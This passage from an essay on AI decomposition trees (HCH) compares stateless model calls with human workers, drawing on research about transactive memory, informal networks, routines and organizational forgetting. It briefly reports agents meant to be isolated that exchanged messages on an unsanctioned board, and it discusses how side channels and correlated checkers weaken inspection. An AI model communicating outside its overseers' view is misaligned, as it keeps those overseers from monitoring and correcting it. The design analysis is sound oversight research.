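The rows overlap, since an analyst who moves alone also moves to a stronger, weaker or equivalent firm. Selection may explain part of the pattern, because rival banks tend to hire analysts at their peak, and people at their peak tend to do worse afterward wherever they work. A bank that hires an entire team may also support it better than it supports a single recruit. But a tendency to decline after a peak can't easily explain why analysts who moved with colleagues, or to stronger firms, showed no significant decline.

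Analysts who moved to weaker firms lost resources as well as their history at the old firm. One who left Merrill Lynch told Groysberg and colleagues that he spent three days getting information from a company, when his old assistant could have got it in under an hour. He then needed industry data that had been readily available at Merrill but that his new employer didn't have. A model call with access to the right database and tools wouldn't have this problem, even if it had little information about earlier work.

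Moves between equivalent firms therefore better isolate the value of history. The new bank had similar resources, but the analyst had to learn different procedures and find out whom to ask. From the third year on, these analysts did as well as those who had stayed. Some of the delay arose because new colleagues resented the stars' pay and withheld information, a problem a stateless worker wouldn't face. However, a stateless worker wouldn't recover by the third year unless someone saved what it learned and gave it back.

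The 2004 article also cites a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, which attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the manager's institution. The 70% can't be used to estimate what a worker with no memory would lose, because an institution contributes research staff, computer systems and reputation as well as shared experience.

### Radios and who knows what

If moving with teammates protects performance, the teammates must supply something that a stranger with the same skills doesn't. Psychologists have studied one candidate in the laboratory, "transactive memory", in which the members of a group know which of them knows what. One member can then forget a wiring diagram because she knows a colleague remembers it.

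In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in a group of three, first to recall the procedure and then to build a radio. People who had learned together stayed together, while those who had learned alone joined strangers who had received the same lesson.

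The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers also watched videotapes of the work and found that members of these groups tended to remember different parts of the job, trusted each other's knowledge of radios and coordinated more easily. Statistically, these signs of transactive memory accounted for most of the benefit of training together.

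A later review of laboratory and field research by Lewis and Herndon (2011) likewise found that groups with better transactive memory consistently performed better. The benefit may also extend beyond the original job. In *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* (2005), groups that already had a transactive memory and had done two tasks of the same type were more likely to understand the principles behind them.

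None of this shows whether people have to train together to get the benefit. Practice in a group might teach members to communicate better in general, or give them knowledge of one another that can't be written down. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000), in *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, tested this with a third type of group, whose members trained separately to build radios. Before the group session, the experimenters gave them written information about how good each member was at the different parts of the task. These groups did about as well as those that had trained together, and both did better than groups of strangers without the notes.

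This is the most encouraging result for stateless workers in the research on shared experience. A short written note largely made up for the strangers' lack of common history. At least for this task, the benefit of having practiced together came mostly from knowing facts that fit on a page. A program can include such a page in the prompt of every model call at almost no cost.

The contents of the page would have to change, though, because copies of one model differ only in what they have read, not in skill. In the bridge example, a useful directory would have recorded that worker C1 had read the entire traffic sheet and that worker C had passed it on without reading it. In a plain tree, nobody can go back to C1 with another question, so the directory would also have to point to the sheet itself and list what nobody had yet asked about it.

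Someone also has to find out what each person is good at before writing it down. The experimenters could test each person's skill at each part of a radio because they knew what the parts were. Building a radio is a fixed procedure that takes less than an afternoon, so a list of who is good at what probably covers most of what a colleague needs to know. Nobody gave Pennsylvania's visiting surgeons a similar page, and it's much less clear that one would have helped. Huckman and Pisano cite research on experienced surgical teams that can operate with hardly any talking. A surgeon could learn from a page that a nurse is excellent at managing the bypass machine, but not how that nurse behaves just before something goes wrong.

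### A worker with vast knowledge and no history

In these studies, people who lacked local history also had limited general knowledge. A language model's pretrained knowledge covers far more fields than one person can study, but it has no task history unless someone supplies it. The results for human workers can't show whether such broad knowledge can make up for the missing history.

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks on those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools.

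Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well, and some programmers reported that the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

Task history should be especially valuable in this setting. The programmers knew why earlier versions of the code had failed and what the project's other contributors would accept. The models could work in more programming languages than any of the programmers, but had no access to earlier discussions unless someone pasted them in. The programmers spent some of their time writing prompts and correcting the models' suggestions.

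The result applies to tools that are now well out of date, and METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, had different results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimates that programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and that newly recruited programmers took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a small slowdown.

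They probably understate the benefit as well. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so the experiment lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR regarded the data as weak evidence about the size of the speedup and set out to redesign the experiment.

The change between the two trials matters more here than either figure. The returning programmers still knew their projects far better than any model did, and the models' weights still didn't change from one task to the next. If the improvement was real, better tools made the missing history less of a handicap without removing its cause. More capable models can search a project's files and test whether a change works, so they need less explanation from someone who remembers the project's history. But neither trial compared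 a model working alone with an experienced programmer working alone, so they can't show how much history a model would need to replace the programmer.

Another experiment varied the project-specific information directly. Programmers often add a file to a project to tell AI agents how the code is organized, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave several coding agents the same tasks with and without such files. The agents generally followed the instructions, but the files tended to lower their success rate and raised the cost by more than 20%. The researchers concluded that unnecessary requirements had made the tasks harder, and recommended including only the minimum requirements.

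This may differ from the radio experiment, where a short note helped a lot, because the radio builders had no other way to learn what their new partners could do, while a coding agent can learn how a project is organized by reading it. A file that repeats what the agent could find out anyway uses up attention and adds nothing. The missing history is more often something like "we tried this library last spring and it lost customers' data", which isn't visible in the current code. Tests of general project descriptions don't show how much a record of such episodes would help. Written playbooks and memory stores for agents are attempts to provide one.

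### Is learning on the job the main thing missing?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks current models are far less useful than their test scores suggest because they can't learn from their work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each attempt, the teacher writes detailed notes on what went wrong, and the next student reads them and tries to play well the first time. Patel argued that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

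He drew on his own attempts to use models to help produce his podcast, for example by rewriting transcripts and selecting clips. The models did these jobs passably but never got better. A human assistant might start out worse but would notice what the audience liked, think about mistakes and improve over months. He also described writing an essay with a model. After he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, its suggestions began to suit him, but this improvement disappeared when the session ended.

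The saxophone is a good example, but it favors Patel's case because playing it is a physical skill and nearly everything that matters is tacit. The radio experiment is a counterexample, since much of what people gained from practicing together could be written down. Most office work falls between the two, and the dispute is largely about how much of what workers learn can be written down.

Patel's essay responded to two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had told him that companies could automate most office work within about five years even if AI methods stopped improving. They argued that the work was valuable enough to justify collecting data on each type of task and training models on that data. A model would then already have the relevant experience in its weights and wouldn't have to learn on the job.

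Patel's main objection is that jobs contain too many small tasks that differ from one workplace to the next. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, published in December 2025, he described a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a standard image recognition problem. Patel replied that it wouldn't be worth building a special training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. People are useful because they can learn such tasks without a special program.

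Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different answer when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He suggested that broad training and what a model can take in from a long prompt might be enough for most of the economic value, and that the need to learn on the job might not be a barrier. A million-token prompt contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

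Amodei cited programming as evidence. Models were already doing much of the work there, and they could read all of a project's code to get what a new employee would have learned over months. Patel replied that programming was unusual because programmers leave so much of their knowledge in the code. A video editor who has spent six months learning a client's taste leaves behind finished videos, but not the reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

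Patel's distinction fits the evidence better than the claim that learning on the job matters equally everywhere. It also helps explain why METR's later result doesn't settle the dispute. Software projects keep records of old versions, test results and discussions that a model can search, so the slowdown in the first trial may have come partly from models that couldn't yet use these records well. Amodei's argument is strongest for work that leaves them and weakest for work like the surgeons', where a team may not know which of its habits save patients.

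Decomposition trees can avoid some of the problem, since a subtask such as "count the vehicles on this sheet" doesn't take months of practice. The worker who splits the task needs more experience. For example, that worker would ask different questions if they knew that this town's engineers usually underestimate repair costs, but they couldn't learn this from a few successful splits of other towns' problems.

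### Shared culture without local customs

The comparison with a new recruit assumes that a model is like a person who has just arrived. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues reject that assumption in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They compare large models with libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use knowledge that others have gathered. In their view, a person who asks a model for advice is using a machine that summarizes and rearranges the recorded work of a great many people, rather than consulting a single intelligent colleague.

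This view helps explain how a model can have wide knowledge but no history, just as a library can hold every textbook on bridge maintenance and nothing about the Mill Street bridge. It also suggests that model calls have an advantage Liang's strangers lacked. Any two calls share a vocabulary, professional conventions and an idea of what a good report looks like, so they can work together without having met, as the members of a film crew can.

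Shared culture of this kind can also hide a lack of local knowledge. Training rewards a model for doing well on average, even if it does somewhat worse in rare situations, and the customs of a single workplace are rare almost by definition. Suppose the town's budget uses "repair" to mean only repainting, because an official began using it that way years ago. A model call would probably read the word in its usual sense, and so would every copy asked to check its answer. A new employee might make the same mistake, but after a colleague corrected her, she would read the next budget correctly. The next model call would repeat the mistake unless someone had added the town's definition to its instructions.

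## Field studies of informal communication at work

A new employee may learn what "repair" means in the town's budget from a colleague in a different department. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Six Myths About Informal Networks*, any executive will admit that an organization chart only partly reflects how people get things done. A plain decomposition tree has only the formal links, so siblings (workers whose subtasks came from the same worker) can't contact each other.

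Researchers have studied informal communication between coworkers by observing offices, interviewing staff and reading what workers write to each other. These studies show in detail what people use such communication for, but rarely how the same people would have managed without it.

### Asking a colleague instead of the supervisor

In 1948 and 1949, the sociologist Peter Blau studied two government agencies of about 20 staff, spending three months in each. One was a federal agency that checked whether employers were obeying a labor law. Swedberg (2023) recounts in *Two Ways of Looking at Theory, Exemplified by The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* that this agency's staff were allowed to consult only a supervisor about a difficult case. Blau found that they often consulted each other anyway.

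Homans (1958), in *Social Behavior as Exchange*, explains why the 16 agents broke the rule against consulting one another. They wrote reports that could lead to legal action against a firm, so they had to take account of many regulations and were often unsure what to do. But they thought that asking the supervisor, who rated their work, would make them look incompetent and hurt their chances of promotion. The supervisor usually let them consult one another anyway.

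Advice from colleagues also had drawbacks. An agent who asked for help admitted to being less able, while the one who gave it gained prestige but lost working time. As requests piled up, the expert felt less flattered by each one and more annoyed by the interruptions. Less able agents therefore limited their visits to the experts and often paired up with someone at their own level, whose advice was worse but whom they could help in return.

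Much of this behavior depends on careers. A model call can't lose a promotion, so it lacks the human agents' reason for hiding a doubt from the worker above it. A program can also run that higher-level worker again for each question, whereas a human supervisor's time is limited. A sibling with the same weights is useful mainly because it may have read something that the worker consulting it hasn't.

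### Stories about broken photocopiers

Talk between colleagues can also help when nobody yet knows what to ask. By 1984, Julian Orr of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto was studying the company's photocopier technicians. *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 2016; first published in 1996) describes how the technicians' talk helped them succeed.

The technicians solved their most baffling faults by discussing them, according to the website Books in Progress. They learned most from what Orr called "war stories", in which a technician described how they had solved a bewildering problem. Technicians told these stories when they knew a lot about a machine but couldn't make sense of the facts. One person's story gave another an idea, and people who hadn't been at the repair could learn from it.

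Suppose a copier jams only in the mornings. A technician who asks what causes jams will get a standard list, but a colleague who remembers a machine that jammed after cold nights because the paper had become damp gives the technician something new to check. The customer may be the only person who has noticed that the jams happen in the mornings. In *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, a review of Orr's book, Geiger (2008) reports that Orr saw the technician's job as maintaining a relationship between technicians, customers and machines.

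This kind of storytelling is difficult to reproduce with subquestions, because someone has to formulate a subquestion before another worker can answer it. A worker could instead post the puzzling facts and ask for similar cases. Because stories are text, they are easier to store in a shared notebook than a surgical team's unspoken habits. But stateless workers have no stories of their own, so the notebook would have to contain cases from earlier runs. We also can't tell from Orr's observations how much longer the repairs would have taken without the stories.

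### A software project in two countries

In *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, Herbsleb and Grinter (1999) studied a Lucent Technologies project that was developing a telecommunications product in Britain and Germany. The project relied heavily on written interfaces. The researchers conducted 18 interviews and read project documents, concentrating on the stage when developers joined the components together.

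Each site built separate components, and written specifications described the messages between them. Each group tested its work with simulators, programs it wrote to stand in for the other groups' components. But the specifications omitted details such as message types and expected performance, so developers filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Tests with the simulators didn't reveal where these assumptions contradicted each other, and developers found the contradictions only when they connected the real components.

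Worker B's cost comparison in the bridge example would also pass any check that relied on B's own assumption about how long a repair lasts.

When developers worked at the same site, chance conversations exposed some of these contradictions. In one case, two people discovered they disagreed about which circuit board would have a particular chip. They settled the disagreement within minutes, though it could have become extremely expensive later. Neither had known of any reason to contact the other, so a better way of asking questions wouldn't have helped them.

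Developers often didn't know whom to ask at the other site, and some looked for names at the bottom of web pages. Developers at one site didn't hear for months about a tool the other site had built, although the tool could have quickly solved problems that were taking weeks. One developer estimated that people at the same site could usually discuss a small change within an hour, but that if the change involved both sites, the discussion would take about a day for a trivial change and several days or more for any other.

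The developers had different native languages and working hours, and some worried that the company would close their site. When someone at the other site said "we can't make that change", the developers often took it to mean that the person didn't want to. Model calls wouldn't have some of these difficulties, because copies of one model share a language and have no jobs to protect. But Herbsleb and Grinter had no similar single-site project for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much of the delay these difficulties caused.

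At first, nearly all the members of the project's board for approving software changes came from one site, and some changes they approved caused problems in code they didn't understand. Adding an architect who knew the other site's code largely solved this. Similarly, a worker who combines answers from two branches may need to know more about those branches than the answers contain.

### Working to rule

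One Lucent tester caused weeks of confusion by following an instruction literally. The documentation said to leave a field blank to see all the faults in the system, and the tester typed the word "blank". A developer at the other site couldn't reproduce the resulting problem and found the cause only by traveling to the tester's site.

Employees sometimes follow instructions this literally on purpose, in a form of industrial action called a work-to-rule. They do only what their formal instructions require, and output falls. The instructions haven't changed, so normal output must depend partly on things employees do without being told. For example, a clerk might telephone a colleague about a missing form when the rules say to send the whole file back.

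But the fall in output probably overstates how much the instructions leave out. Employees who want to pressure an employer have a reason to choose the slowest reading of each rule, and they may also stop putting in extra effort.

A model call has no such grievance, and its pretrained knowledge can fill many of the gaps. It would probably type nothing when told to "leave blank". But it has no information about this office's practice of telephoning about missing forms unless someone has written that down.

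### Maps of who asks whom

Managers may not know how much work depends on informal contacts. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, found that managers could often describe the contacts of the five or six people closest to them but were usually wrong about everyone else. Their method starts with a questionnaire about whom employees go to for advice, would trust with a concern and talk to every day. They recommend ignoring any answer that the person named doesn't confirm. A computer program then draws separate maps of the advice, trust and communication networks.

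In one case, the head of a computer company set up a task force from all its divisions to plan a new strategy. He chose a respected engineer to lead it, but within two months it was deadlocked. The engineer had many links on the advice map, because colleagues relied on him for technical help, but only one on the trust map. The head added a second leader whom many employees trusted, and the group made significant progress over the next two months.

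The researchers also studied 24 branches of a bank whose management had ordered staff to communicate more. The most profitable branches didn't have more communication links than the others. But branches with two-way communication between people at all levels were 70% more profitable than those where it mostly went one way.

These findings are weaker than they may seem. The company cases use fictional names and come from firms the researchers had worked with, and the task force might have made progress anyway. The bank figure is a correlation, and people may find it easier to talk openly in a branch that is already doing well.

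The trust map has no obvious counterpart in a tree whose workers have no departments to defend. The bank result may be more useful to designers. If two-way exchange explains part of that result, they might get some of the benefit by allowing follow-up questions between levels, as in strong HCH, without connecting siblings.

### Isolated workers who built a forum

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, was closer to a plain tree than any of these workplaces were. The researcher Lilly Irani writes that Amazon's engineers originally built it to find duplicate product pages. They wanted tasks so simple and unambiguous that people could complete them without coworkers or direct managers. Requesters, the site's customers, rarely answered workers' complaints. One large requester told Irani that the time spent looking at an email cost more than the worker's pay.

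Some Mechanical Turk workers found each other outside the platform, on a forum called Turker Nation, which Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues studied in *Being A Turker*. One of the researchers spent more than 200 hours over seven months reading its public discussions. Members shared tips and small programs that helped them work. The largest public area was for discussing requesters, because Mechanical Turk let requesters see workers' records but gave workers no ratings of requesters.

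The members wanted to earn money, and much of their talk was about which jobs were worth taking. That information wouldn't be useful in a model call. The study also covers a single forum with mostly American members, so it can't show how isolated the average worker was. But it shows that designers can't assume workers are isolated just because their tasks don't require them to talk.

Informal communication between workers can undermine checks that rely on their agreement. Irani describes requesters who gave several workers the same item and treated the most common answer as correct. If some of those workers had discussed the item on a forum, the requester could have mistaken one person's opinion for several independent ones. Designers of AI systems cannot assume that their agents are isolated either. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages on an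 unsanctioned board.

### Cliques and shared mistakes

Homans discusses an experiment by H. B. Gerard that suggests how conversation makes people's opinions less independent. Groups met to discuss an industrial relations case and predict its outcome. Gerard told some groups that their members would like each other very much, and others that they wouldn't especially like each other. Later, he asked each person again in private.

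Among people who had strongly disagreed with their group, 44% of those in the "likable" groups moved toward the group's opinion, compared with 9% in the other groups. Among people who had disagreed only mildly, the figures were 12% and 15%, so the effect wasn't general. The promise of being liked gave people no new evidence about the case, and Homans suggests that they traded some of their independence for acceptance.

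Copies of a model may converge even if they have no wish to be liked. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies see each other's estimates, the estimates moved much closer together but kept their shared error. The earlier formula for independent opinions shows what this can do to a check. Suppose the errors of five checkers have an average correlation of 0.2 when they work separately. They are then worth

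5 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8

independent checkers. If reading each other's notes raises the correlation to 0.7, they are worth only about 1.3. Talking could still be worthwhile if it made each checker much more accurate, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than before.

Informal networks can also divide an organization. In one bank branch that Krackhardt and Hanson mapped, the staff who worked on Saturdays and at quiet times had become a separate group that worked in its own way and rarely dealt with the others. At another bank, 80% of tellers left, many of them following colleagues they trusted. Informal contacts can spread rumors as well as useful warnings, and the people who hear a rumor may have no better way to check it than a worker in a decomposition tree does.

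### Rebuilding side channels in a tree

Designers can give a tree some of these functions without copying an office's whole social life. The table lists possible replacements and the work each would add for a person inspecting a single step.

| What people get from informal talk | What a tree could use | What an inspector would also have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Help from someone who has read the relevant material | A reference to that worker | The follow-up questions and answers |
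| Stories about earlier faults | A shared notebook of past cases | The entries the worker saw and where they came from |
| Knowledge of whom to ask | A directory of what each worker has read | The directory as it stood at the time |
| Chance discovery of a contradiction | A worker who compares assumptions from different branches | The assumptions and the comparison |
| Quick agreement about who does what | Messages between siblings | Every message that affected the step |

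References wouldn't have exposed the Lucent disagreement about the chip, because neither developer suspected it. A tree could rely less on luck to find such disagreements if every worker listed its assumptions and one more worker compared all the lists. In the bridge example, that worker would see A's 15-year estimate next to B's 30-year assumption. One call could compare hundreds of such statements.

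The comparison would miss any assumption that B failed to identify. Another worker could read B's full reasoning and list its assumptions, but a copy of the same model may overlook the same ones B did.

Messages between siblings would let A and B settle the matter themselves, but they create many more places for a mistake to enter. A plain tree with n workers has n − 1 links. If any two workers can exchange messages, there are

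n(n − 1) / 2

possible links. The bridge example has seven workers, so the number rises from 6 to 21. With 100 workers, it rises from 99 to 4,950. Most pairs might never exchange a message, but an inspector would have to know which ones did.

A shared notebook needs only one link per worker, but a bad entry can reach everyone at once. In the ten-level tree described earlier, a persuasive message from the bottom had to pass eight readers before it reached the top. If the top worker reads a notebook that anyone can write in, the message can reach the top directly.

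Side agreements can also make a step misleading when someone inspects it alone. At Lucent, developers often refined the specifications informally and usually didn't record what they had agreed. In one case, they agreed that one component would check all the data it sent to another. The testers didn't know this, so they sent bad data to the second component and wasted time reporting bugs when it failed. Suppose workers A and B agree that A will convert all costs to today's prices. An inspector who sees only B's step may report a missing conversion, while one who has heard about the agreement may accept B's figures without checking that A did the conversion.

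A program can reduce this problem by attaching every agreement to the steps it affects and saving the exact version of the notebook each worker read, which people can't do with a hallway conversation. Ought prefers records that no one can alter, and these let an inspector reconstruct what a worker knew. But each step then takes longer to inspect, and the inspector may have to trace an entry back through several branches to find out whether it was true.

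Designers can also give the workers who produce an answer more access to the notebook than those who check the answer. Checkers who read the notebook first may repeat its mistakes, but without it they may misunderstand local terms. One compromise is to give checkers the notebook's definitions at the start, such as what the town means by "repair", and withhold its conclusions until they have recorded their own.

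## Organizational routines and model distillation as stores of know-how

Firms keep much of their know-how in organizational routines, which are repeated patterns of joint action that a group uses to do recurring work. Routines can preserve know-how that no one thought to write down. For example, when a hospital shift ends each evening, the nurses may visit the beds in the same order and mention the same few things about each patient, without written instructions to do so.

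The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms remember by doing, meaning that a firm keeps a skill mainly by using it. A shipyard that hasn't launched a ship for ten years may have forgotten how, even if it still has the drawings. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), Nelson and Winter, writing with Becker and Lazaric, describe routines as the place where an organization keeps its capabilities.

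Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, explain that organizations store know-how by drawing conclusions from past events and turning them into routines that guide later behavior. A shipyard that once lost a ship to a bad weld might have a second person inspect every weld from then on. New employees benefit from the lesson without hearing about the accident, but they also can't tell when it would be safe to stop the second inspection, for example after the yard buys a machine that doesn't make that kind of mistake.

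A stateless worker can't remember the accident either, so it depends even more on stored lessons. Developers can store them in a model's weights by training it on earlier work, or write them down and add them to the prompt.

### A card game for two players

Routines are hard to observe in a working firm, so Cohen and Bacdayan had pairs of people develop one in a laboratory by playing a card game called Target the Two (*Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, 1994).

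The game uses the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on the table, one of them in a "target" position. The players take turns exchanging their card for one on the table, and they win by getting the two of hearts into the target position. One player may replace the target card only with a card of the same color, and the other only with a card of the same number. They can't talk or see each other's cards.

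Suppose the target card is the four of clubs. The pair can get to the two of hearts by two routes:

- The number player replaces the four of clubs with the four of hearts, and the color player replaces that with the two of hearts.
- The color player replaces the four of clubs with the two of clubs, and the number player replaces that with the two of hearts.

The better route depends on the deal. If the number player holds the four of hearts and the color player holds the two of hearts, the first route takes two exchanges. The second would take at least four, because both players would have to pick up a different card first.

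Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with many pairs. He points out that each player has to discover their own subgoals and coordinate with their partner. The number player, for example, has to learn that putting down the four of hearts is useful even though nobody is trying to win with that card.

Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs developed interlocking habits that made them fast and reliable, but they kept to those habits even on deals that called for a different approach. Cohen and Bacdayan attribute both results to procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is fairly automatic and hard to put into words.

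Each player's memory holds only half of the routine, so a pair can lose it when one partner leaves. Two calls to the same model don't have this problem, since either call could play either part. But they can't develop a habit over many deals, because each deal would be their first.

*Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines* (Miller, Choi and Pentland, 2012) simulates how routines form when people have procedural memory (for how to do things), declarative memory (for facts they can state) and transactive memory (for who knows what). A prompt can give a model call declarative and transactive memory as text. A procedural habit like the card players' would have to come from training, unless someone could describe it well enough for a newcomer to follow.

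### How quickly firms forget

If firms remember by doing, they should forget when they stop. Economists look for this in learning curves, which show the cost of each unit falling as a firm gains experience. The simplest learning curve counts every unit the firm has ever made. To allow for forgetting, researchers use a stock of experience, K, that shrinks a little each month:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

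Here q(t) is the new output in month t, and λ is the share of the old stock the firm retains. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing.

Suppose a shipyard with λ = 0.75 builds ten ships a month. Its stock of experience settles at 40 ships, because at that level the yard loses a quarter of the stock, or ten ships' worth, each month and gains ten. In general, the stock settles at q/(1 − λ). If the yard then stops work for three months, the stock falls to 30, then 22.5, then about 17. If doubling the stock reduces the labor per ship by a fifth, the first ship after the break will take about 32% more labor than the last one before it.

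Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated λ for the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by the researcher César Hidalgo, who puts their estimate at a loss of 15% to 25% a month and a later one by Peter Thompson at 3% to 6%. The table shows what these rates would imply.

| Monthly loss | λ | Experience left after a year without work | Time to lose half | Stock at ten ships a month |
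|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months | 40 ships |
| 15% | 0.85 | 14% | 4.3 months | 67 ships |
| 6% | 0.94 | 48% | 11 months | 167 ships |
| 3% | 0.97 | 69% | 23 months | 333 ships |

Under the older estimates, a yard has to relearn almost everything after a year's break, while under the newer ones it keeps about half or more of what it knew. Even the newer estimates may overstate forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used National Archives records to account for changes in the types of ship each yard built and concluded that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero".

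The estimates differ so much because researchers can't observe forgetting directly and instead infer it from costs, which also change for other reasons. An earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), raised the same problem about learning. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose substantially, but the yard was also using more equipment per worker and building ships that were more likely to develop dangerous fractures. A simple learning curve would have attributed the entire increase in output per worker to experience.

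According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, an influential study of organizational forgetting used data from the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed. Two economists who had analyzed costs at another manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, asked whether, when production slows, costs rise because workers forget or because of other disruptions. For example, costs could rise when a factory cuts output and moves people between jobs, even if no one forgets anything.

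Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, collected weekly data over a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania. They found that production costs fell as stores gained experience, but that the experience soon lost its value. As an illustration of how weekly losses compound, a store that kept 90% of its experience from one week to the next would have 66% left after four weeks.

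The 36 stores were all part of one chain but belonged to ten franchisees. Knowledge spread only between stores with the same owner, so a shared brand wasn't enough to spread what one store had learned.

A model whose weights no longer change has λ = 1 and q = 0. Its ability to read an inspection report doesn't fade after a quiet month, but reading ten thousand reports adds nothing to its stock of know-how. Copying the model also gives every worker all of that know-how, which the pizza chain couldn't do. The hard part for a tree of model calls is making q greater than zero.

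### Staff turnover and set procedures

People also take experience with them when they leave. A plain tree assigns each subtask to a worker who has never seen the project, which is like replacing an organization's entire staff between tasks.

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, examined 48 months of turnover in the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But turnover did no harm at stores where managers insisted on the chain's standard procedures, and it did marked harm where they tolerated deviations.

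This is good news for designers of trees, because a procedure is text that a stateless worker can follow. It also seems to contradict Clancey's view that a workplace would collapse if its staff followed the policies literally. Both can be true if the strict stores had good procedures and employees who still used common sense in applying them. Managers who enforce procedures may also be better at other parts of their job, so the procedures may not explain the whole effect.

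Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that consists of repeating known tasks. Restocking a shelf and counting the vehicles on a traffic sheet are such tasks, but deciding how to split a question that nobody has asked before is not.

Procedures may also protect an organization from turnover only up to a point. Wynen, Van Dooren and Mattijs (2019) followed 30 divisions of one agency and found that, for tasks with many prescribed rules, performance was best at a moderate rate of turnover. An AI decomposition tree that uses a new model call for every subtask has far more turnover than any normal agency. However, each model call is exactly as capable as the last, while a departing clerk's replacement may be less skilled.

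Even someone with a clear procedure has to know where to look. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, observed a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a large Silicon Valley company. In one call, an employee wanted to buy eyeglasses at a discount, but the provider had no record that she was covered. The agent, whom the researchers call Joan, did the following within the first few minutes:

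1. She opened a record in the call-tracking system, so that colleagues could later see what had happened.
2. She looked the caller up in the employee phone list.
3. She wrote the caller's social security number on a piece of scrap paper, because the benefits database was on a terminal behind her cubicle.
4. She walked to that terminal, chose it over another one that held a different database, and looked up the caller's coverage.

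The researchers conclude that the hotline had many small memories rather than a single large one. Joan hardly processed the information, and her skill was knowing which memory to use next. An agent given all the company's records but no guidance on when to use each one would lack the part of the job that Joan had learned.

### Who writes the procedure for HCH?

HCH's workers don't remember earlier questions, so their procedures matter a great deal. AI safety researcher William Saunders thought people often misunderstood why HCH might be safe because of how they pictured these workers, and he described three possible pictures.

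In the first, which he called "Mechanical Turk", a man named Bob takes small jobs through Amazon's website. He answers or splits each question without a special procedure. Any argument that the system is safe has to rely on Bob's good intentions, his human way of thinking, and other people's ability to read what he writes.

A team of safety researchers led by Alice builds the "lookup table" without Bob. They write down 100 million possible queries and, for each one, the subquestions to ask and a simple program to combine the answers. The "human" in HCH then only looks up the right entry. An argument for safety would depend on the team's expertise, proofs about the table and tests of the whole system.

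In the "overseer's manual", Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions, and Bob studies and applies them. The team also runs many trials with people like Bob, so it knows roughly what he will do. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could write out the German for every ten-word English sentence, but a school can train a person to translate any of them. Bob similarly acts as a compressed version of a lookup table too large to write out.

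Compression matters because the table would take one person more than 800 working years to write, at one minute for each of its 100 million entries. Even then, the entries might not cover every question.

Saunders considered the Mechanical Turk picture incomplete because he doubted that Bob's good intentions would be enough as the system grew. Bob's workers might accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. The other two pictures let a team think about such dangers in advance.

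A commenter objected that this also gives up part of what made Christiano's approach attractive, the hope that a system that learns to reason as people do would cope with problems nobody had foreseen. With a lookup table, the researchers again have to find and solve every important problem before they start. Saunders largely agreed, but he thought the manual was less fragile than the table. Bob could still understand a question that contained a typing error, even if the table might have no matching entry. The team could improve the table by adding misspelled versions of each question and a thousand test questions to detect when something had gone wrong.

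He admitted that Bob's common sense would help less if each worker saw very little text, because Bob would have little to notice. A strict text limit therefore makes the manual more like the table. A designer who relies on short, isolated subtasks can't also count on the workers to catch what the procedure missed.

### Training a model on the tree's answers

Workers don't have to read a manual if its contents are already in their weights, and iterated distillation can put them there. In the 2018 paper that introduced the method, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe four processes that run at the same time, with X standing for the current model:

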